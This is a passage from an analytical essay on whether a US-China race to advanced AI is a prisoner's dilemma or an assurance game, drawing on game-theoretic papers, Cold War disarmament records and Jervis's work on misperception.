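*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other as well as cooperate. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round sabotage is the dominant strategy, so both sides choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repetition, which can restore cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Conditions for cooperation appear only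 when Root adds existential and other large-scale risks that build up over time.

Root's starting point only holds if sabotage is a realistic option. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that it is in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed state over research that seems harmless. But they say a state might still take the risk if it could see its rival gaining a decisive lead.

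*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma by changing what states are assumed to want. Each state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Since safety work slows the growth of capability, each state cuts it as far as it can. The paper's justification is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from badly controlled AI is in the future. The security payoff doesn't include catastrophe, which amounts to setting C to zero.

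Even so, the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma only if the rivalry is intense. Suppose racing adds 2 to a state's capability and holding back adds 1. If ψ is 2, mutual restraint is worth −1 to each state, a mutual race −2, racing alone 0 and holding back alone −3, which is a prisoner's dilemma with a g of 2. If ψ is 0.5, however, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 and a mutual race is worth 1, so both states would rather race than have an agreement. This is a deadlock, in which the states have no shared interest in a pledge that mistrust could undermine.

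### Models that find an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want America to race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival. They argue that these same premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it could also use it to take power at home.

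In Katzke and Futerman's game, the United States and China each either build superintelligence or refrain. Each gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table matches its text only if the second number in each cell belongs to the state that chooses the row.) On the scale used above, g and l are both about 0.11, so a state could face nearly a 90 per cent chance that its rival would cheat and still do better by refraining. The numbers are only illustrative, but Katzke and Futerman conclude accordingly that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

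The argument depends heavily on the premise about survival. A state that wants only to be safe gains little from winning, so its W is low, while a state that wants to dominate others has a higher W. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a survival-minded state builds. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds out of fear of what China will do, not out of a desire to win.

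*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues that the game depends on the risk of losing control of superintelligence. It assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds it. A side that builds alone either wins or loses control, which dooms both sides. Losing to the other side is as bad as winning is good, and if both build, each has an even chance of coming first. If winning is worth 1 and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone at a 10 per cent risk of doom is worth 0.9 − 0.9, or 0, the same as mutual restraint. Above 10 per cent, the game is an assurance game. If doom is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1 per cent.

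The post was a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". On the post's assumptions, the threshold is 50 per cent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The post also points out that the horror of losing can never make the game a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not affect the choice between building alone and mutual restraint.

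That is correct, but a state that dreads losing is still more exposed if its rival races, so it needs more trust in that rival to keep the pledge. In the post's model g and l are always equal. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 12 per cent, both are about 0.81. The game is then an assurance game, but a state would keep the pledge only if it were at least 81 per cent sure that its rival would too. If the rival is equally likely to keep or break the pledge, racing is the better choice until the risk of doom reaches about 18 per cent. When the risk is between 10 and 18 per cent, an agreement is possible but fragile.

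Two shorter essays favour cooperation on other grounds. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) appeared in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched some recent American models. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is ten miles away, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. By the same logic, the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more attractive a truce becomes, at least if both are averse to risk. They allow that AI might differ from a footrace because a bigger lead could bring ever larger rewards, but reply that in such a contest effort brings the least benefit when the two sides are level.

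In their Fortune essay *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) call AI competition a stag hunt because a company can exclude people from its model, but one person's use of the model doesn't stop another from using it. The "stag" is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes and partly the gains from jointly developing AI commercially.

Neither essay shows that a state would keep an agreement it could safely break. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the two runners would rather cancel the race, and Goldstein and Salib accept that each country would worry about the other racing in secret. Babic and Wong's point about shared use applies better to commercial models than to military power, whose value depends largely on how it compares with a rival's.

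### When one side is ahead

The models so far treat the two countries as equals, except for the footrace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if some of the benefits spill over. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both. Pausing removes that risk, and one of the two still wins in the end.

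This last assumption gives the laggard less reason to pause, because it will probably lose the safer contest too. In the formulas in the paper's appendix, suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. If the two states are level, both will keep to a pause as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning an equal contest, it will keep to a mutual pause however mild the catastrophe, but the laggard will do so only if the catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is twice as bad, the frontrunner pauses even if it expects the laggard to race, and the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls "subversion".

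So one state's g can be below 1 while the other's is above 1, even when both are in the same contest and see the danger the same way. The paper describes the temptation to cut corners as greatest when the states are neck and neck, but in its formulas the lagging state's temptation keeps growing as it falls further behind. That result matches Goldstein and Salib's view.

Some conditions make a self-interested moratorium easier. For two evenly matched states, the harm a catastrophe must do to make a moratorium worthwhile falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the loser of a race that ends safely keeps 30 per cent of the value of a win. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. If the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about nine times the value of a safe win, each of two evenly matched states would pause even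 if the other raced. Pausing would then be a dominant strategy, so a false belief about the rival would do no harm. The paper leaves such beliefs aside, so it shows when a moratorium would serve both states but not whether they would recognise this.

### When the race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe does not slow a race that is under way. In the paper's scenario, two states are close to deploying AGI, and each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer equally no matter who deployed it. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same under both options and cancels out of the comparison.

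For example, suppose that deployment costs 1, a safe AGI is worth 5 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and deployment has an even chance of causing a catastrophe that does 10 in damage to each state. Going first is worth 2.5 − 5 − 1, or −3.5. Letting the rival go first is worth −5. Each state therefore rushes to deploy, although both expect to be worse off than if neither had. Making the catastrophe ten times as damaging would lower both payoffs by the same amount and leave the choice unchanged. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows with the damage a catastrophe would do.

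This is compatible with the models in which a high cost of catastrophe makes a pledge possible, because it answers a different question. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race starts, while his own model takes the rival's acceleration as given. In an assurance game, too, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Tan's result shows that raising C won't stop two states from racing once each is sure that the other will race, so the belief that the rival is racing becomes decisive.

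The cancellation also requires that holding back alone does not improve safety. Abraham and colleagues assume this too, since one accelerating country is enough to inflict the full harm on both. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a state that pauses may still win, and would do so safely, so its restraint lowers the overall risk even when its rival races.

A state has more reason to race if it believes its rival is careless. In the example, suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 30 per cent. Letting the rival go first is now worth −7, which adds 2 points to the advantage of going first. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium". It is larger the worse a catastrophe would be, so a government can race harder because it takes the danger seriously. Its rival could easily mistake that fear for a desire to dominate.

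### How large are the three numbers?

Nobody has measured r. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15 per cent on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. But these surveys cover the total danger from AI, while r is only the risk that racing adds, so a government also has to estimate how much of the danger would remain if both sides went slowly.

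Estimates of W vary at least as widely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the LessWrong post quotes, thinks that a state a few months behind might never catch up. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that others expect espionage to erase any lead. RAND researchers modelled competition between blocs and found that gaps close under some conditions and grow irreversibly under others, though many of the key factors are deeply uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, observes that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave no decisive advantage.

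Losing is also worse if the winner would abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that has gained a decisive advantage and alone knows whether it would use that advantage against the other's sovereignty. A state that fears such a rival has high exposure, however tempted it thinks the rival is to break the pledge.

The prize W and the risk r may also rise together. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely. If faster growth doubled W from 3 to 6 but raised r from 10 to 40 per cent, g would fall from 2 to 0.8. Someone who argues for racing because the prize is enormous therefore needs to explain why the risk would stay small.

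As for C, a catastrophe that ended human control over the future would be worse than almost any defeat, so models that include it tend to produce an assurance game at fairly modest risks. A state that considers subordination to its rival equally bad may still race, but out of fear rather than temptation.

### A rival's estimates are part of its payoffs

A state acts on its own estimates of r, W and C, even when they are wrong. Suppose the true r is 25 per cent, and W is 3 and C is 7 for both countries. If Beijing believes that r is 10 per cent, its g is 2 and it will break a pledge that it would keep if it knew the true r. Washington would be right to expect Beijing to cheat, but wrong if it concluded that Beijing wanted domination more than safety.

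If Beijing puts r at 25 per cent but Washington thinks Beijing puts it at 10, Washington will mistake a security seeker for an exploiter, even if it knows exactly how much Beijing values victory and fears catastrophe. Misjudging a rival's payoffs in AI will usually mean misjudging its beliefs about how dangerous racing is, how much a lead would bring, or how bad a catastrophe would be.

This differs from the usual picture of a hostile or peaceful rival, because new evidence can change a state's estimates quickly. An alarming accident could raise both governments' estimates of r and turn two exploiters into security seekers within weeks. A breakthrough that made AI look easy to control could do the reverse. Even a correct judgement of Beijing's payoffs by Washington could be out of date a year later.

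*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the perceived danger of AI has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, new safety institutes and polls in which about 60 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. This evidence shows what experts and the American public think, but it shows much less about the estimates of danger that officials in Washington act on, and even less about the estimates that officials in Beijing use.

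### Each commitment is a separate game

The two countries may be playing different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models make strategic choices, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. It treats setting common standards as a coordination game, in which each side mainly wants to match the other. These are the paper's classifications, not findings about governments, but the formula for g supports the idea that the game can differ by issue.

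A state that secretly let AI decide on nuclear launches might gain some speed, but it would risk an accidental war. If the advantage is worth less than the safety that a kept pledge brings, W is below 1, and the state will honour the pledge as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. This may not be true of every state. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

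A ban on large training runs is harder, because a state that broke it might gain an enormous lead. A broad limit on military AI is harder still. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian uses of general-purpose AI, and would see a great deal that a state wanted to keep secret. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise because it would need huge data centres, though they accept that more efficient methods could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect such methods to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

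A government therefore cannot infer much about how a rival will treat one commitment from how it treats another. If Beijing kept its word on nuclear weapons, Washington would learn little about whether Beijing would respect a limit on training runs, for which Beijing's g could be several times as high. A state's refusal to limit training also does not prove that it would break every other pledge.

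### Whose payoffs?

These models give each country a single set of payoffs, but no country makes decisions as a single actor. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of AI development, but acknowledge that states, firms and researchers compete in several overlapping races. A company that profits from a lead and bears only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe can have a g above 1 even when its government's g is below 1. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the American technology industry.

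Individual leaders also have personal stakes. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that superintelligence might extend a decision-maker's life, which would make winning quickly worth far more to that person than to the country. The post's author replied that government officials mostly do not think this way, though the heads of AI companies might.

A country's behaviour can be hard to interpret because so many people influence its decisions. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, which critics condemned as sacrificing national security. Rendall and colleagues cite such decisions as evidence that the United States has not consistently been racing. A Chinese analyst could take the same decision to mean that Washington puts a low value on winning, or only that chip exporters prevailed in that particular policy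 dispute.

Elections can also make a country's payoffs harder to judge. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a party competing for the presidency every four years may make choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest, but it leaves domestic contests out of its model. If two successive administrations both have a W of 3 and a C of 7, but the first puts r at 25 per cent and the second at 10 per cent, the country's g rises from 0.5 to 2. A rival that had judged the first administration correctly would then be wrong about the second.

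## Did the Cold War superpowers misjudge each other's payoffs?

Models of an AI race can only suggest what a government's payoffs ought to be, but researchers can also ask people close to power how they rank the outcomes and how they think the rival ranks them. The closest anyone has come to measuring such misjudgments this way is *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985), a study of the nuclear arms race. It combined survey data from the US Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both governments' public declarations.

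Game theorists had usually treated the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous concluded that it was probably better described as a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most wanted both to disarm but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one with nuclear weapons.

The two tables below show how this works with invented numbers. The value of g is 0.75 for a security seeker and 1.5 for an exploiter, and l is 0.25 for both. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

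**The game as Washington sees it**

| | The Soviet Union disarms | The Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States disarms** | 1, 1 | −0.25, 1.5 |
| **The United States arms** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

**The game as Moscow sees it**

| | The Soviet Union disarms | The Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States disarms** | 1, 1 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| **The United States arms** | 1.5, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

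Each government knows its own payoffs but misjudges its rival's. In both tables, the only stable outcome is for both to arm. If both governments knew the true payoffs, mutual disarmament would also be stable.

Neither table is a prisoner's dilemma, since each government thinks that only the other would cheat. Plous emphasised that players in a prisoner's dilemma share one view of the payoffs, whereas players in a perceptual dilemma hold different views, neither of them accurate. Plous later compared strategies for the players in an experiment, reported in a second paper titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), and returned to the choice between the two models in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993).

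### Do the answers prove a mistake?

Suppose each side tells a researcher that it would rather both disarm than be the only one armed, but that its rival would prefer to be the only one armed. If both are sincere about their own preferences, both are wrong about each other, and Plous is right. If both are presenting themselves as more peaceful than they are, each is right about the other, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one is sincere, that side has judged its rival correctly. The answers would be the same in every case, so the finding depends on whether the respondents described their own preferences truthfully.

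Senators had a reason to say they preferred mutual disarmament, because it sounded better than wanting to be the only nuclear power. They also risked little by saying so while total disarmament remained a distant prospect. A senator whose true g was 1.1 would look like a security seeker after understating it by only 0.2. Expressing a hostile view of Moscow was also politically comfortable, so both answers may have exaggerated the gap between the two sides' preferences.

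Senators at least have some power over the outcome, since a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of them. The Soviet evidence is weaker because people standing in for a foreign elite report what they think its members want, which is itself a judgement about someone else's payoffs. If they are wrong, the study has compared American beliefs about Moscow with other beliefs about Moscow. The public declarations don't solve this problem, because governments write them to make a good impression.

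### What officials wrote and what outsiders thought

The evidence on how each government described the other is firmer. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) commissioned the political scientist Daniel Frei to study this. His *Perceived Images* (1986) draws on about five years of official documents that reflected the top leadership's views, and on interviews with officials in both capitals, including members of the US Joint Chiefs' staff and the Soviet General Staff. In the foreword, UNIDIR's director, Liviu Bota, described the results as a "confrontation of irreconcilable views".

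Frei devoted a separate chapter to American academic writing, because scholars often influenced officials. It covered whether Soviet aims amounted to a struggle for victory and what motives lay behind them, including ideology and an obsession with security. These readings imply different values of g. A state set on victory is likely to be an exploiter, while one obsessed with security may only have a very high exposure, and could arm just as heavily for that reason. The chapter also examined what American scholars assumed about how Moscow saw the United States, which is a second-order belief.

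Frei deliberately kept his own judgement out of the chapters on each side's views, so they record what each government believed about its rival without testing whether those beliefs were true. He warned that the documents reveal declared policy, and that governments have more room for practical cooperation than their statements suggest. The images also changed over time. According to Frei, the two sides emphasised cooperation more in the early 1970s than in the Cold War years before that or in the early 1980s. A survey from 1985 therefore can't settle whether the superpowers misjudged each other throughout the Cold War.

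A 1990 study instead surveyed Australians from the federal parliament, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups. They saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma, and often considered both countries aggressive, although the groups differed.

This is weak evidence against Plous. Outsiders mostly judge governments by what they do, which looks the same in both models, so we would expect these answers from the Australians whichever model is correct. The answers are of some use in checking whether the senators flattered their own side. Australians had no need to make either superpower's preferences look good, and Australia was an American ally, yet many of them thought the United States was aggressive too. This is a reason for caution about the senators' account of American preferences.

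### The Soviet offer of May 1955

Comparing public statements with what officials said in private is a better way to check them. Historians can do this for the American side of the mid-1950s disarmament talks because they can now read the secret minutes.

After years of very slow disarmament talks, the Soviet Union accepted several Western positions at once on 10 May 1955. According to Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, these were the West's limits on troop numbers, its timing for nuclear disarmament, and a single body to supervise the process. The limits were 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The Soviet Union also proposed a ban on nuclear tests, and control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack.

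The French delegate said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true", and the American delegate was pleased that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas. But eight days later, over Soviet protests, the Western majority adjourned the talks until after a summit of heads of government. On 6 September the United States placed a "reservation" on all the disarmament positions it had taken before the summit.

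The West had reasons to doubt the offer. It wanted inspectors to go wherever they judged necessary, while Moscow would admit them only to agreed places. Moscow conceded in its proposal that a state could secretly make nuclear weapons despite international control. The proposal also called for all overseas bases to close within about two years, and left it to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, to punish violations. Only three months earlier, the Soviet Union had gone back to demanding the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, before changing course again. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have timed the offer to influence the mood before the summit.

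So it is unclear whether Moscow would have kept such an agreement. Judging by the American records, Washington may not have wanted one.

### Did Washington want an agreement?

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified documents that misjudgment did not change the outcome of the talks. He argues that the game was deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual arming to mutual disarmament, so American officials could have been entirely wrong about Moscow without changing the result. He also thinks the case counts against explanations based on leaders' psychology, and puts more weight on the domestic coalitions that favoured arming.

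Many of the documents support him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) advised that any disarmament agreement with Moscow would seriously harm American security. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1955) records a January meeting where officials discussed a Defense Department paper which held that no disarmament would serve American interests for the foreseeable future. One official asked whether they should follow the paper's idea and design a plan to be as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson rejected this, and the meeting agreed to look for a plan in good faith.

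On 26 May 1955, sixteen days after the Soviet offer, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, presented a new policy. Its first point, according to the National Security Council's minutes, was that the United States should stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. By December, Stassen's group had decided that substantial disarmament was not in the American interest and that it would be best to stabilise forces at about their present level. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that in that case "we could not go on much longer pretending" to favour reductions, according to his note the next day (Dulles 1955, *Memorandum of a Conversation*).

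However, an official who says that an agreement would harm the national interest might prefer an arms race to a kept agreement, or might value a kept agreement highly but expect the other side to cheat. A security seeker with a g of 0.5 and an l of 2 that sees an 80 per cent chance of Soviet cheating would value disarming at 0.2 − 1.6, or −1.4, and arming at 0.1. It would oppose the agreement as firmly as a government with deadlock payoffs, but evidence of Soviet good faith could change its mind.

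The minutes contain both kinds of reasoning. The Joint Chiefs based their advice on "the entire pattern of past Soviet conduct". At the January 1955 meeting, the deputy defense secretary worried that the United States would honour an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union, and that a totalitarian state could rearm faster. These arguments about what Moscow would do could be mistaken.

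Other remarks concern what Washington wanted to keep. When the National Security Council (1956) discussed Stassen's plan the following January, Treasury Secretary George Humphrey called nuclear weapons America's one great advantage and opposed limiting them while Soviet conventional forces remained unlimited. Stassen wanted 30,000 to 40,000 inspectors, but even with them the United States would not eliminate its existing nuclear weapons, stop testing or make drastic cuts in its forces for about five years. It would agree to stop making new nuclear material for weapons once inspection was working.

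Evangelista's label therefore fits the elimination of nuclear weapons better than an inspected halt to production. Even for elimination, motives are hard to tell apart. Officials believed that no inspectors could find every bomb already built, so someone who refused to give up the last weapons might have been guarding an advantage or fearing that Moscow would hide a few of its own.

This also shows a limitation of Plous's survey, which compared having nuclear weapons with giving them up. A person's preference between those two outcomes doesn't reveal whether they would accept a partial limit. Stassen's group disliked deep disarmament but was willing to freeze forces under inspection, while a senator might have liked the idea of a world without nuclear weapons but rejected every partial limit on offer.

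The Soviets were suspicious too. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 28 July 1955, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told him the idea was impractical and mainly propaganda. The American records suggest that this was partly fair. Six months later, Dulles predicted that Moscow would "never, never agree" to the inspections Stassen's plan required, and he thought the world would doubt that the plan was offered sincerely.

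But a government can expect a refusal without hoping for one. In the same discussion, Eisenhower said that the United States was piling up weapons because it did not know what else to do, and that they would never make it safe. He also said that it was negotiating sincerely but had good reason to doubt its opponent's sincerity. A security seeker that suspected its rival of being an exploiter would talk this way. Khrushchev may have understood the terms of the American offers correctly but misjudged what Eisenhower wanted.

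### From warheads to AI

The Cold War evidence makes a perceptual dilemma in the 1980s plausible but doesn't prove it. For 1955, the evidence points to both real reluctance and fear of cheating, with officials in the same government disagreeing about how much to offer.

The same difficulties affect judgements about AI. Rendall and colleagues think that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. They observe that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first, but add that it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. The qualification "in public" matters. In 1955 the American government publicly supported disarmament while its advisers were turning against it, so a rival that relied on its speeches would have misjudged it.

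The argument about rearming also applies to AI. A state that pauses its AI programme keeps its chips and engineers, and its rival will wonder which of them could restart sooner. American officials in 1955 thought a totalitarian state could rearm sooner, and their successors could easily think the same about China.

The payoffs differ more between the nuclear and AI races. A country with the world's only nuclear weapons would have had little to fear from its own arsenal except accidents, but a country that raced alone to build superintelligence could lose control of it. A government that takes this danger seriously is less tempted to race, so officials who say they would prefer mutual restraint on AI may have a selfish reason to mean it that Plous's senators lacked. They have that reason only if they believe in the danger, and the Cold War surveys offer no evidence about whether they do.

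Verification also differs, because the superpowers already had bombs that inspectors might never find, whereas a pledge not to train a more powerful AI system concerns something that does not yet exist. Once someone has trained such a system, inspectors might again fail to find it, because its files are easier to copy and hide than a warhead.

Access to private records is the hardest thing to reproduce. Evangelista used, for example, a memorandum on Stassen's proposals that Wilson sent to Eisenhower in June 1955. American officials withheld much of it in 1982 and published it in full only in July 1989, after Evangelista had requested it. Governments negotiating over AI have to judge each other's payoffs without such records.

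## Why do governments overrate a rival's wish to defect?

A government without access to a rival's private records has to infer what the rival wants from what it does, builds and announces. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argued that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than those states are. He thought that leaders had wrongly expected a major hostile act more often than an aggressor had lulled them into a false sense of security, though he gave no count of cases. In *War and Misperception* (1988), he pointed out that scholars study conflict more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately states see each other when they get along.

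If Jervis was right, governments tend to overestimate the probability that a rival is an exploiter. Some of the reasons he gave are errors of judgement, but a government can also act on suspicion without making an error.

### Fitting the evidence to the image

People tend to see what they expect. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits in the wrong colours, such as black diamonds. The viewers took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis argued that officials likewise interpret new information about a rival's actions to fit the image they already have.

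After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck mainly wanted to preserve the status quo, but for at least ten years most European statesmen believed he was planning further aggression. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier ones to prepare for war, and the statesmen judged them by what he had done before.

Jervis did not think this was irrational in itself. A well-supported belief should survive a few facts that don't fit it, especially when the rival may be trying to deceive. The mistake is to count an event as confirmation when another explanation fits it equally well. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing is an exploiter, and then observes five events, such as the opening of new data centres, that would be just as likely if Beijing were a security seeker. These events are not evidence about Beijing's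 preferences, so the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If Washington instead treats each event as one and a half times as likely if Beijing is an exploiter, its estimate will rise to about 65 per cent.

According to Jervis, an existing image has most influence when the evidence is ambiguous and officials are confident in their view. It also survives more easily if contradictory evidence arrives piece by piece, because officials can explain away each piece. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, adds that leaders lack feedback. Weather forecasters learn to predict rain well because they soon find out whether they were right, while leaders have very few cases to learn from when judging nuclear crises or untested military technology. She expects the problem to be worse under rulers who face few institutional limits and choose advisers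 for their loyalty.

Several of these conditions hold when a government judges a rival's AI programme. The same data centre can train a commercial chatbot or a military system, and the government may not learn for years, if ever, which one the rival was training.

### Seeing a single plan

Officials know how much of their own government's policy comes from bargaining, confusion and disobedience, but they see only the policy that a rival's government ends up with. Jervis argued that they therefore imagine the rival to be more centralised and disciplined than it is.

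In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, which made both governments more suspicious. Anyone who believes that a government ordered its agent's rash act will see the act as evidence of bad faith, even though an agent's rashness doesn't show whether his government would keep an agreement.

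This mistake is most likely when officials know little about how the rival makes decisions, or hear from only one part of its government. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly thought that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, who belonged to a minority that favoured acting alone. States that relied on German diplomats to learn about Nazi foreign policy were also often misled, because those diplomats generally did not know Hitler's plans or did not sympathise with them. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, suggests that the United States and China are poorly placed to avoid such errors. Few people in either country speak the other's language, and travel between the two has declined since the Covid-19 pandemic.

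### Character and circumstance

Jervis argued that officials usually attribute a rival's unwelcome actions to its motives and overlook the possibility that the rival is reacting to something they did. When the rival does something welcome, they overrate their own influence. For example, American representatives protested to the new Bolshevik government in Russia about several of its actions, and when it changed its position, they largely credited themselves.

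Together, these two habits make it hard for a rival to earn trust. Suppose Beijing slowed an AI project after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. Washington might attribute the slowdown entirely to the controls and learn nothing about Beijing's preferences. If Beijing later sped the project up again, Washington might blame Beijing's ambition.

Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's lasting traits even when circumstances explain it. Abbe describes studies in which Americans knew that a speaker was paid to defend a position but still assumed that the speaker believed it. She sees the same error in Iraq in 2003, when the American-led authority purged senior members of the Baath Party because it assumed they were true believers loyal to Saddam Hussein.

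Time pressure and fatigue strengthen the bias, because they make people want a quick and final answer. In one set of experiments that Abbe reports, Americans who badly wanted such an answer relied more on the traits of individuals, while Chinese participants relied more on the traits of groups. Abbe concludes from a large body of research that East Asians generally pay more attention to circumstances than Americans do. But a rival state is a group, so Chinese officials may still misjudge one. The cultural differences may also be smaller than this research suggests, since a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve mental tasks found very few.

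### Peaceful aims that seem obvious

A government that means no harm tends to assume that its rival knows this. If the rival then arms, the government is more likely to suspect ambition than fear.

In 1907, the British diplomat Eyre Crowe argued in a memorandum that Germany threatened British security and should be contained. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office's permanent staff, replied that foreigners who read the British press must see the empire as "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes" that screamed whenever anyone approached. Jervis says that few others in England could believe anyone saw them this way.

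He thought this kind of blindness was hardest to overcome when the rival's view conflicted with a nation's image of itself. For example, the British did not like to think of themselves as selfish, nor the Germans as aggressive.

Power may also increase suspicion. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that people who feel their country is powerful perceive more threats. In an experiment, Americans perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was declining. In American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, a sense of American power was associated with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If the same is true of AI, a country with a growing lead could become more suspicious of its rival.

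It is still unclear whether the British overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War. Jervis wrote in 1968 that Foreign Office officials had, but by 1988 he thought that historians still could not be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct. Sanderson could have been right that Britain looked threatening even if Crowe was right that Germany was a threat.

### Suspicion without error

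A government can prepare for an exploiter while believing that its rival is probably a security seeker. Jervis noted that officials often think they are "playing it safe" when they treat a state with unclear intentions as hostile, and that this may be sensible. They may reasonably judge that the expected harm from an unnecessary arms race is smaller than the expected harm from mistakenly trusting a hostile state.

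A government with a g of 0.5 and an l of 2 has a mistrust threshold of 20 per cent. It will refuse an AI pledge whether it sees a 30 per cent or a 90 per cent chance that its rival is an exploiter. If inspections or other protections cut l to 0.4, the threshold rises to about 56 per cent. A government that refused out of caution, at 30 per cent, will now sign, while one convinced of its rival's bad faith, at 90 per cent, will still refuse.

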